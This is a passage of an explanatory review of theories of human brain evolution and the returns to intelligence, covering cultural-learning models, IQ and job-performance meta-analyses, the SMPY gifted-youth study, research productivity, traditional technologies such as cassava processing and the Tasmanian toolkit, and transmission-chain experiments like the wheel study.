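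The model predicts a stronger correlation between brain size and group size in species that learn mostly from others (0.72 in the simulations) than in species that learn mostly alone (0.42). In real primates, the correlation between group size and the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is between 0.48 and 0.61. The model does less well on the time that young animals spend learning. In simulated species that rely on copying, the correlation between learning time and brain size is only 0.17, whereas the nearest measure in real primates gives 0.61. The exact simulated figures depend on the settings the researchers tried, so the pattern matters more than the values.

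### Brains for outwitting rivals

Another explanation is that people needed large brains mainly to compete with one another. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) models males who invent strategies for winning mates and learn them from others. Genes control how easily a male learns and how many strategies his brain can hold. Both abilities reduce survival, and neither helps without the other.

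Little changes for thousands of generations, until a population happens to have both abilities for long enough to benefit. Learning ability and brain capacity then rise rapidly, because males who know more strategies win more mates. Growth stops when the disadvantages of a larger brain match the benefits, or when capacity reaches the maximum the model allows.

The strategies become simpler over time. A complex strategy tends to help a male more, but simpler ones spread faster because they are easier to learn. A larger brain therefore doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated culture.

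This model also relies on learning from others, so it overlaps with the cultural explanation. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) argues that the two explanations are compatible, because a cultural process can favour larger brains whether people copy skills for making tools or for winning mates. The remaining disagreement is over which skills mattered most.

### How to tell the explanations apart

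The two models that include copying differ on the effects of unequal reproduction. In the model by Gavrilets and Vose, brains grow larger when the most successful males father more of the young. Muthukrishna and colleagues find that highly unequal reproduction favours large-brained individuals who learn alone, and that their populations often go extinct. They also find that cumulative culture is most likely when reproduction is fairly equal. Better estimates of how unequally early humans reproduced would help researchers choose between the models, but fossils provide little evidence of paternity.

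The speed of brain growth may be more informative. Gavrilets and Vose find that large increases can evolve within 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation. They describe the increase in our own species as a runaway process lasting a couple of hundred thousand years. But *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) describes brain size tripling over 2.5 million years, through several bursts and some gradual growth. A single runaway process does not fit that history well, though a series of smaller ones might.

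Cultural explanations predict that brains grew as shared knowledge accumulated, which can be checked against the dates of tools and fossils. In González-Forero's model, brains can reach the 1,000 grams of *Homo erectus* without cumulative culture but need it to grow larger. Muthukrishna and colleagues also allow that something else may have enlarged brains before cumulative culture began. Early brain growth without complex tools would therefore not refute either model. The archaeological record is a poor test of the explanation based on competition, because social strategies leave no tools behind.

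Comparisons with living animals give mixed answers. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that ecological factors, especially diet, were consistently associated with brain size in primates, with some evidence for a link to sociality as well. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* (2024) reports that the distance a primate species travels each day predicts its brain size better than population density does. But Muthukrishna and colleagues expect large brains to go with both rich environments and large groups, so finding either link would not rule out their account. The causes of brain growth may also have differed in humans.

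Each model shows that its assumptions are enough to make brains grow, but quite different assumptions can produce the same result. Gavrilets and Vose say they were testing whether an explanation is plausible, not proving it. González-Forero makes a similar point about his model.

A stronger test would be to run many versions of competing models and compare each with the same fossils and growth records. This has only recently become practical, because one run of González-Forero's model now takes about four minutes instead of about three days, which cuts a full comparison from roughly 800 years to months. The rival models would first have to make predictions in the same units. González-Forero's predicts brain mass in kilograms at every age, but the other two use arbitrary scales for brain size that can't be compared directly with a skull.

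## Test scores, research effort and results in humans

The models of brain growth assume that a larger brain holds more skill and that skill brings in more food. Researchers can check similar links directly in living people by comparing brain volume with test scores, and test scores with success at work. Economists have also measured what happens when many more people work on a problem.

### What the tests measure

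Most intelligence tests combine reasoning, verbal and numerical problems. Unlike the mouse lemurs, people who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, and psychologists attribute this pattern to a single general ability. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* (Kuncel and Hezlett, 2010) describes all such tests as measures of acquired knowledge and skill. A score therefore depends partly on what someone has had the chance to learn, and is only an indirect measure of intelligence. Test questions are also short and have known answers, unlike most problems in research or business.

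Test designers usually set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15 points. About 2 percent of people score 130 or higher, at least two standard deviations above average.

A correlation, *r*, shows how closely two measurements go together. If the correlation between test scores and some outcome is 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average do 0.3 standard deviations better than average on the outcome. The correlation doesn't show that intelligence caused the difference, and it describes only the people measured. If an airline hired only people with an IQ of exactly 130, IQ could not explain any differences between its pilots, but flying would take as much intelligence as before.

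### Brain volume

Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive capacity, which is probably too high. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants in total and found a correlation of 0.24. They also found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished.

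Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* by registering their analysis in advance. Among 13,608 British adults, brain volume had a correlation of 0.19 with reasoning test scores after they adjusted for sex, age, height, social background and ancestry. They consider this consistent with earlier results, given how imprecisely the test measured intelligence.

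These correlations mean that brain volume accounts for about 4 to 6 percent of the variation in test scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3 or 4 IQ points above average. Natural selection could have acted on a link this weak over many generations, but a person's brain volume is a poor predictor of how clever they are.

### How well scores predict job performance

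For more than two decades, the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put it at 0.31. The two estimates differ mostly because researchers disagree over how to correct the raw correlations, which average between 0.2 and 0.3 in these studies.

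One correction is for errors in measuring performance. Most studies rely on a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. To estimate the correlation with performance itself, researchers divide the raw figure by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the correlation between the two supervisors' ratings. For the data behind Schmidt and Hunter's estimate, that gives

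0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

Another correction is for *range restriction*. An employer can rate only the people it hired. If it hired partly on test scores, few low scorers are in the data and the correlation comes out too low. Hunter raised the figure by 42 percent to allow for this:

0.36 × 1.42 = 0.51

Sackett and colleagues reject this second correction. The data came from US Employment Service studies, mostly of people already in their jobs, and employers had not used the test scores to hire them. The range of scores could have narrowed only indirectly, for instance because employers chose people by interview and cleverer people interview better. To narrow the range as much as Hunter assumed, the employers' hiring method would have to correlate at least 0.80 with the test. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between ability tests and other hiring methods were around 0.50.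 They left the correction out, added newer American studies and two sets of European ones, and arrived at an average correlation of 0.31 between ability tests and job performance. On their figures, structured interviews, in which the employer asks planned questions and scores the answers consistently, predict performance better, with a correlation of 0.42.

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenge the advice not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* infers that range restriction is similar in studies of job applicants and of current employees because their raw correlations are similar (0.23 and 0.21). Similar correlations could also mean that neither group had much restriction, so this is weak support for a large correction. The paper's better argument is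 that workers' scores varied about a third less than those of the whole workforce, and that educational requirements don't easily explain this, since only 4 percent of the studies covered jobs that required a degree.

Some researchers think even the old estimate was too low. Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued in 2006 that earlier methods had understated the correlation by about 25 percent, which would put it above 0.6. Sackett and colleagues, in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, support corrections when a study provides the necessary information. They object to guessing the amount of restriction when the study doesn't say how employers chose their workers.

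Newer data give lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a raw correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. The corrected figure varied between settings, and if that variation follows a normal distribution, the true correlation would lie between about 0.08 and 0.36 in 80 percent of settings.

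Intelligence may be as useful at work as it ever was. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity coefficients*, also found a steep fall in the correlation between test scores and job performance, which they attribute to education. Employers now use degrees to screen applicants, so the people who apply for a given job are more alike in ability than they used to be. Like the airline's pilots, they differ too little in intelligence for it to explain much of the difference in their work. On this account, a high figure may have been right for the workforce of the time, even though it is too high for today's.

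Supervisors' ratings may also miss part of what intelligence contributes. Hunter (1986) reported that ability correlates much more strongly with objective tests of people's work than with their supervisors' ratings. The dispute continues, and several of the critics published a joint reply, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, in September 2025.

### A useful average and a poor guarantee

A correlation of 0.31 means that test scores account for about 10 percent of the variation in job performance between workers (0.31² = 0.096). This percentage does not measure how much the job depends on intelligence.

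Now take someone with an IQ of 130. Assume that scores and performance both follow normal distributions, and measure performance in standard deviations from the average:

predicted performance: 0.31 × 2 = 0.62
spread around the prediction: √(1 − 0.31²) = 0.95

Average performance is 0.62/0.95 = 0.65 spreads below the prediction. In a normal distribution, 74 percent of cases lie above that point, so this person has about a 74 percent chance of performing above average. This chance depends on which estimate of the correlation is right.

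| Estimate | Correlation | Variation explained | Chance of above-average performance at IQ 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 5% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 74% |
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 88% |

This should matter to an employer who hires hundreds of people. On the middle estimate, about 24 percent of people with an IQ of 130 would be among the best tenth of performers, compared with 9 percent of people with an IQ of 100. But an employer who hires one person with an IQ of 130 still has about a one-in-four chance of getting a below-average worker. Health, effort, experience, luck, the quality of the boss and abilities the test doesn't measure could all contribute to the rest of the variation.

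### Does more ability still help at the top?

The best-known evidence against the common belief that ability stops mattering above some level comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Most participants took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, before they turned 13. Ordinary tests for that age can't separate them, because nearly all get close to full marks.

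Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe a comparison of more than 2,300 participants in the top 1 percent of ability. More than 25 years after the test, the top quarter of the group were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent or a very high income.

Some of the advantage may come from learning faster. *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (Lubinski, 2025) reports that 12-year-olds who score as well as the average college-bound high school senior can learn a full high school course in three weeks. Those who match the top 5 percent of seniors can learn twice as much in that time. The first group later earned doctorates at 10 times the general population's rate, and the second at 20 times.

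Among 320 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) who were in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44 percent earned a doctorate, compared with under 2 percent of the general population. Fifteen percent earned a patent, compared with about 1 percent of the general population.

#### How the children entered the study

The comparison with the general population is misleading because of how children entered the sample. Talent searches invited children who scored in the top few percent on school tests to take the SAT (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). A child whose parents ignored the invitation never entered the study. Parents who have a 12-year-old sit a college entrance exam probably encourage education in other ways too, so ability may not explain all of the twentyfold difference in doctorates.

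Comparisons within the sample are more convincing, because everyone in it came through a similar process, but they still don't isolate ability. The highest scorers may have had the keenest parents or the best schools, and a high score may have attracted extra teaching. Two findings partly address this. Lubinski reports that ability still predicted creative work among people with the same level of degree, after researchers allowed for university prestige. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports the same pattern within the top 1 percent in random samples, which don't depend on parents accepting an invitation.

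Selection can also make ability look less important than it is, as range restriction can in hiring studies.

A single score also leaves out a person's particular strengths, so two people with the same overall ability can suit quite different problems. In one SMPY group of 563, 160 people had published research or secured a patent by the age of 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 explained 10.5 percent of the variation in which of four fields they contributed to, and a test of spatial ability explained another 7.5 percent.

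The SMPY results are good evidence against a threshold above which more ability stops helping, at least within the range the study covers, but they don't show that returns to intelligence stay constant across that range. Counts of patents and doctorates measure how often people reached a certain standard and give little information about how much better the most able people's work was.

### Reasoning about politically charged data

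Ability might help less when people care which answer is right. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* with 1,111 American adults, whose skill with numbers they also measured. Some participants saw results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The large number 223 makes the cream look effective, but only 75 percent of its users improved, compared with 84 percent of the other patients. People who were better with numbers were more likely to notice this difference.

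Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Here, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

The finding became well known, but other researchers have struggled to replicate it. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people interpreted the data to suit their politics, but did not find that numerate people did so more than others. When participants had to consider competing interpretations before choosing one, the numerate were more likely to choose correctly, even if the answer went against their political beliefs. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) also failed to reproduce the original effect in *A preregistered replication of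 motivated numeracy*.

So there is no longer a good reason to think that ability generally makes political bias worse, but the replications don't show that it removes the bias. Ballarini and Sloman's result suggests that able people may need a prompt before they use their skill to check an answer they already like.

### More researchers, less progress from each

Societies can also put more intelligence into a problem by hiring more people to work on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the results by defining

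research productivity = rate of progress / number of researchers

Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown roughly 35 percent a year. By the 2010s, keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

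For the United States as a whole, they measured progress by the growth of *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. The growth rate of total factor productivity has fallen by a little under half.

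One possible explanation is that problems get harder. Researchers solve the easy ones first, and each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The chip industry fits this explanation well, because its companies had strong commercial reasons not to waste researchers but still needed more and more of them to maintain the same pace of progress.

A competing explanation is that societies use the extra researchers poorly. Several teams may race to make the same discovery, or scientists may choose safe projects because those win grants. People who join a field as it expands may also be less able or less suited to it than those already there.

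Waste would have to be extreme to explain the figures by itself. Even if duplication were so common that useful effort rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, a 23-fold increase in researchers would give 4.8 times as much useful effort, and research productivity would still have fallen more than eightfold. If problems had not become any harder, useful effort would have to be lower today than it was in the 1930s. That seems unlikely, though total factor productivity is a crude measure of new ideas and also depends on much besides research. Harder problems probably explain more of the fall in research productivity than waste does.

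The studies measured the effect of adding researchers, not of making them more intelligent, so under either reading we can't infer what a much more intelligent researcher would achieve. The two effects may differ. For example, a thousand average chess players voting on every move may still lose to one grandmaster.

A 41-fold fall in output per researcher is compatible with both high and low returns to intelligence. If output fell because problems have become harder, a more intelligent researcher might solve many that defeat everyone now working on them, or the remaining problems might depend on slow experiments that faster thinking would not speed up. If it fell because of waste, a more intelligent researcher might choose better projects and do alone the thinking that now takes a committee, but could still lose a year to grant applications. To measure the returns to intelligence, economists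 would have to compare researchers of different ability who work on the same problems with the same equipment. The closest thing to such a comparison is the record of patents and publications in SMPY, which covers ability only up to about the top 1 in 10,000 people.

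## Traditional technologies built up by trial and error

The engineers and gifted children in those studies could all draw on schools, books and other people's inventions. Anthropologists have looked for cases where people had to manage without such help, or relied on techniques they did not understand. These cases are the main evidence for the third step of the argument, that people solved many of their hard problems through cumulative culture rather than individual insight.

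*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) makes the best-known version of the case. People lived in almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago, and the paper argues that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of them. It accepts that humans are probably cleverer than other animals, which is the usual explanation for their spread.

A person stranded among the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic would face winter months that average between −25 and −35 °C. Inuit women sewed parkas from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and used bone needles so fine that the thread filled the holes they made. Families burned seal fat in soapstone lamps because there was no firewood. Hunters had only driftwood, horn and antler for bows, so they made the bows short and lashed woven sinew along the back for strength. The newcomer would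 need to know most of this, and a good deal about sea ice, before the first winter ended.

Boyd and colleagues argue that a species gains nothing from copying if it only saves individuals the effort of learning everything for themselves. Copiers do well while they are rare, because most of the people they copy have learned directly from the world. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, and what they learn goes out of date when conditions change. Copying keeps spreading until a copier does no better than someone who learns alone, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

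So culture has to improve knowledge as well as share it. People can do this by experimenting when the evidence is clear and copying when it isn't. They can also start from a bow that already works, so that a small change, even a random one, has a fair chance of making it better. And they can copy whoever does best. A boy who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, and his own bow improves even though only the plaiting matters.

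Some real customs seem to work like this. In the Fijian communities that researchers studied, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea creatures, which protects them from toxins. The women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

### Cassava

Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* gives cassava, a starchy root from South America, as a more demanding example. Cassava contains a compound called linamarin. In an intact root, linamarin stays apart from the enzyme that breaks it down, but grating or chewing mixes the two and produces hydrogen cyanide. Bitter varieties contain the most linamarin, but many farmers prefer them, partly because the poison deters pests.

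The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon eat bitter cassava safely. They process it over several days:

1. They scrape and grate the roots, which brings the enzyme into contact with the linamarin.
2. They wash the pulp and separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. Much of the poison leaves with the liquid.
3. They boil the liquid, which drives off the cyanide and leaves a drink.
4. They let the starch and fibre stand for two days, while more of the linamarin breaks down.
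5. They bake what is left, and most of the remaining cyanide escapes as gas.

A clever newcomer might well boil cassava roots and skip the other processing steps. Boiling reduces the bitterness and prevents immediate stomach trouble, so this would seem to work, but the heat also destroys the enzyme before it has finished breaking down the linamarin, leaving some in the food.

The harm from eating poorly processed cassava takes a long time to appear. The body can turn small amounts of cyanide into a less toxic compound, using sulphur from protein. Where people get little iodine, that compound contributes to goitre, a swelling in the neck. People who eat a lot of poorly processed cassava and little protein for weeks or months can develop konzo, a permanent weakness or paralysis of the legs. The cause is hard to spot because others who eat the same meals stay well, and because hardly anyone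 sees the illness where the traditional method works.

Portuguese traders brought cassava to Africa without the Amazonian processing methods, and Henrich points out that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem there centuries later. Ignorance is only part of the cause. Many African farmers know that bitter cassava is poisonous and soak or ferment it effectively, and outbreaks of konzo tend to come during droughts and wars, when hungry families cut the processing short.

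The slowness of the harm also creates a difficulty for Henrich, whose account explains why people would keep the procedure better than it explains how they found it. If a mother can't tell that skipping a step will hurt her children years later, her neighbours will also struggle to tell whose method is worth copying. Perhaps some steps spread for other reasons, such as taste or the fact that dried cassava keeps longer than fresh roots.

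### The Franklin expedition

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them near King William Island, the home of the Netsilik, a Central Inuit people. The expedition had brought food for three years, and when it ran short the men tried to walk out. According to Boyd, in *Culture*, all 129 died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. Lead from their tinned food may also have weakened them.

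Boyd and colleagues point out that the sailors had the same natural intelligence as the Netsilik and two years to use it. They contrast Franklin with the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903. Amundsen went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive a dog team. His expedition survived and became the first to get through the passage.

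Franklin's men had other disadvantages besides their lack of local knowledge. Amundsen had six companions to feed, while Franklin had more than a hundred. Boyd and colleagues call King William Island rich in animals, but they also describe the Central Inuit's habitat as harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards, and say that people there lived in small groups. Even skilled hunters might not have found enough game to feed 129 people in one place. The sailors also had no dog teams, no store of autumn caribou skins and no relatives who could sew them, and by the end many were probably too ill to learn to hunt seals. The disaster is therefore good evidence that ordinary intelligence can fail without local knowledge, but weak evidence of how much that knowledge alone would have helped.

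### Lost technologies

Boyd and colleagues also describe a people who lost some of their ancestors' techniques. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older Polar Inuit in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but couldn't make them. They could no longer hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish in nearby streams. About 40 years later, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

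This is hard to explain if people can easily reinvent what they need. But the survivors were few and may have had little time or material to spare for failed experiments.

Tasmania is a larger and much more disputed case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that some of this difference arose because Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At one site, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones had disappeared by then too.

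Henrich's explanation is that there were too few people to learn from. In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky and do better, and the next generation copies them. Average skill changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α is how far the most likely copy falls short of the original, β is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. Suppose that β is 1, that α is 8 for a hard skill and that it is 7 for an easier one.

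| | *N* = 4,000 | *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard skill | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Easier skill | +1.9 | +0.5 |

In Henrich's model, when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the hard skill starts to decay while the easier one keeps improving, even though nobody becomes less intelligent. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800 to 1,000 learners when Europeans arrived. He thinks the model fits the archaeological record there, in which bone tools disappeared while stone tools became somewhat finer.

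In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the assumptions of Henrich's model and its fit with the evidence. They cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mostly from their parents. If people learn only from their parents, or copy whatever is most common, population size no longer affects skill in the way Henrich describes. Henrich had calculated in 2004 that learning partly from parents would slow the change in skill without altering the population size at which skills start to decay, as long as people copied the best person the rest of the time. Vaesen had been less critical in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), concluding that Henrich's model "largely withstands" more conservative assumptions.

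Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model treats skill as fixed, when people can practise more. A group that gets worse at net fishing doesn't have to give up its nets either. With fewer people to feed, it might be content with a smaller catch.

The archaeological objection is more damaging, because Henrich's model predicts the loss of complex skills, and Tasmanians seem to have lost simple ones. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* summarises a review which found that they lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich would call many of these later items simple, since he defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. Other researchers count a tool's parts, or ask how far the parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative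 Culture*, found that population size matters much less when complexity is defined by how far the parts depend on one another. Without measurements of α and β for the actual tools, it is hard to say which ones the model predicts people would lose.

One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear in the archaeological record after fish bones disappear.

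Another possibility is that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate and ate similar animals but used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it less likely that climate alone explains the difference, but two places can differ in many other ways.

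Statistical comparisons of many societies have given conflicting results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more varied and complex toolkits. Yet Collard also co-wrote the 2016 critique, which concludes that the evidence as a whole does not support the models. Defenders can reasonably reply that a census of one group is the wrong measure, because *N* includes people in neighbouring groups who learn from one another, but this makes the theory very hard to test on prehistoric people. The Polar Inuit are better evidence that useful knowledge can disappear, because visitors recorded what they lacked and what happened when they got it back.

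### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans succeed mainly because they occupy a *cognitive niche*, meaning that they live by reasoning about cause and effect. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison, armour and speed over many generations. A person can predict how an animal will behave, design a trap, see it fail and fix it within a lifetime, and often within days, which is too fast for the prey to evolve a new defence.

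Pinker argues that intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. Culture matters in his account because people can tell one another what they have found out, so one person's discovery benefits many others with little extra effort. People pass on an understanding of how things work along with the technique, and they can use that understanding to change the technique when conditions change.

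Tracking is a good example for his side. San hunters in southern Africa infer an animal's species, condition and likely route from faint marks on the ground, and argue about what the marks mean. They learn the general skill from others, but they can't copy the answer because each trail is new.

In 1997 Pinker wrote that an inventor "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and produces something new. Henrich and Muthukrishna quote this in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) as an example of the "Great Brain" theory of innovation. They reply that several people have often invented the same thing independently, as with calculus and the telephone, because the necessary ideas were already in circulation. This only partly answers Pinker, since many mathematicians had access to much the same ideas as Newton and Leibniz but did not invent calculus.

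Henrich and Muthukrishna also argue that culture makes individuals cleverer by giving them thinking tools such as number systems and fractions. If so, part of what Pinker credits to intelligence is a product of culture. The two sides still disagree about whether people usually understand the techniques they pass on.

### What Hadza bow makers know

Among the Hadza, who hunt in Tanzania, more than 95 percent of men own a bow. Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) interviewed 64 skilled Hadza bow makers aged 15 to 77 from five camps (Arizona State University, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). The researchers asked how a small change to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot, and compared the answers with engineering research. One question was about brace height, the distance from the string to the inside of the bow. Increasing it shortens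 the distance over which the string pushes the arrow, so the arrow flies more slowly.

The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones, and no small group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance.

This counts against the idea that people must fully understand a complex tool before they can make it and teach others to. It is weaker evidence about how the bow developed, because today's makers may have inherited a feature from someone who understood it but passed on only the habit. An interview may also miss practical knowledge, since a maker can know by feel how to fix a slow bow without being able to predict the effect of changing one measurement alone. Harris does not think the two accounts exclude each other, and found that some features of the weapon were more closely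 tied to causal knowledge than others.

### How blind is trial and error?

Researchers call variation *blind* when the changes people try are no more likely to work than changes made without understanding the problem. Blind variation can be deliberate, as when someone tries to improve a bow by guessing. Variation is *directed* when understanding makes useful changes more likely. Henrich leans towards the blind end, attributing much of the improvement in technology and skills to people copying "lucky errors and occasional experiments". Other researchers, sometimes known as the Paris school, think learners reconstruct a technique as they work out what it is for, and improve it by reasoning.

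Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, treats this as a matter of degree, which he calls sightedness. He claims nearly everyone now agrees that culture has some sightedness. The time saved by even a little sightedness depends on the arithmetic of search.

The kayak rudder of West Greenland developed through a mix of deliberate design, imitation and accident. When guns arrived, hunters couldn't use them at sea because the kayak drifted off course while they took aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and the hidden plates worked. Hunters went on improving the design for another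 50 years.

Boyd and colleagues tell this story to show how much copying and accident can achieve. But it began with Reimer, who had identified the problem and borrowed a relevant idea from another kind of boat. He was pursuing the right kind of solution, although he got the details wrong.

Even if every variant were an accident, people would still need intelligence to choose which ones to keep. In Tierra del Fuego, making a bone-tipped arrow took 14 steps and seven tools, and small mistakes ruined the arrow's flight, so a learner needed a good memory and close attention. Boyd and colleagues say that people could build up complex techniques with only enough intelligence to tell successful teachers from unsuccessful ones, but that can take quite a lot of intelligence. A hunter may bring home more meat because he has sharper eyes, better land or a lucky month, and someone who copies his bow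 will then learn nothing useful.

Combining parts from two good designs also requires some idea of whether they will work together. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which reports an experiment on basket making, suggests that people can often work backwards from a simple tool to how someone made it. This is less plausible when people can't see how the tool works.

Complexity alone does not prove intelligence. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human tools were not obviously more complex than things made by animals with limited cognition. Cultural evolution produced these tools much faster than genetic evolution could have, and better guesses and judgement might speed it up further.

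### Harmful customs and missing cases

Copying can also preserve harmful practices. Until the 1950s, the Fore people of Papua New Guinea ate their dead relatives, including the brain, as an act of mourning. This spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that killed up to about 200 people a year, most of them women and children. Symptoms could take decades to appear, and the Fore blamed sorcery. As with cassava, the delay hid the practice's effect, but here that helped a harmful custom persist.

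Boyd and colleagues expect that people who copy common practices or prestigious people, even against their own judgement, will also pick up bad practices whose harm isn't obvious. If so, a custom's long survival is only weak evidence that it works.

The famous examples are also a biased sample. Explorers who starve near well-fed villages make a better story than explorers who survive, and few writers collect traditions that make no difference. To find out how often tradition beats reasoning, researchers would have to choose customs without knowing in advance whether they worked. The Fijian and Hadza studies are a partial improvement, because the researchers questioned many people about one practice instead of collecting anecdotes.

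The cases show that people can pass on a valuable technique without fully understanding it. Nobody involved was much more intelligent than the rest, so the cases leave open whether cleverer people would have found the technique sooner. In 1981, during a drought in northern Mozambique, more than a thousand people developed a paralysis called konzo. Within a few years, investigators traced it to cyanide from cassava by comparing diets and testing blood. Their deliberate search found a slow and well-hidden cause quickly, though it relied on laboratories and a long tradition of chemistry as well as intelligence. A cleverer investigator might have suspected cassava sooner, but would still have needed evidence from people who had already fallen ill.

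## Laboratory experiments on copying and invention

Nobody tested the hunters of West Greenland while they were improving the kayak rudder, so it is hard to know how much their understanding of it improved too. In a laboratory, researchers can follow a small technology from its first version and test its makers at each stage. They usually do this with a *transmission chain*, in which each participant works on a problem and passes the result to the next, who tries to improve it. Each person counts as one generation.

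### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes and timed it as it rolled about a metre down sloping rails. Each spoke held a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels.

Two properties determine the wheel's speed. A wheel with its weights close to the axle has a low *moment of inertia*, which makes it easier to set spinning. A wheel also gets a better start if its *centre of mass* is above the axle and towards the downhill side. But shifting the centre of mass requires moving some weights outwards, which raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel balances the two.

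The researchers put 70 French students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Pay depended on the student's own wheels and on how well the next person did, which gave students a reason to leave good designs behind.

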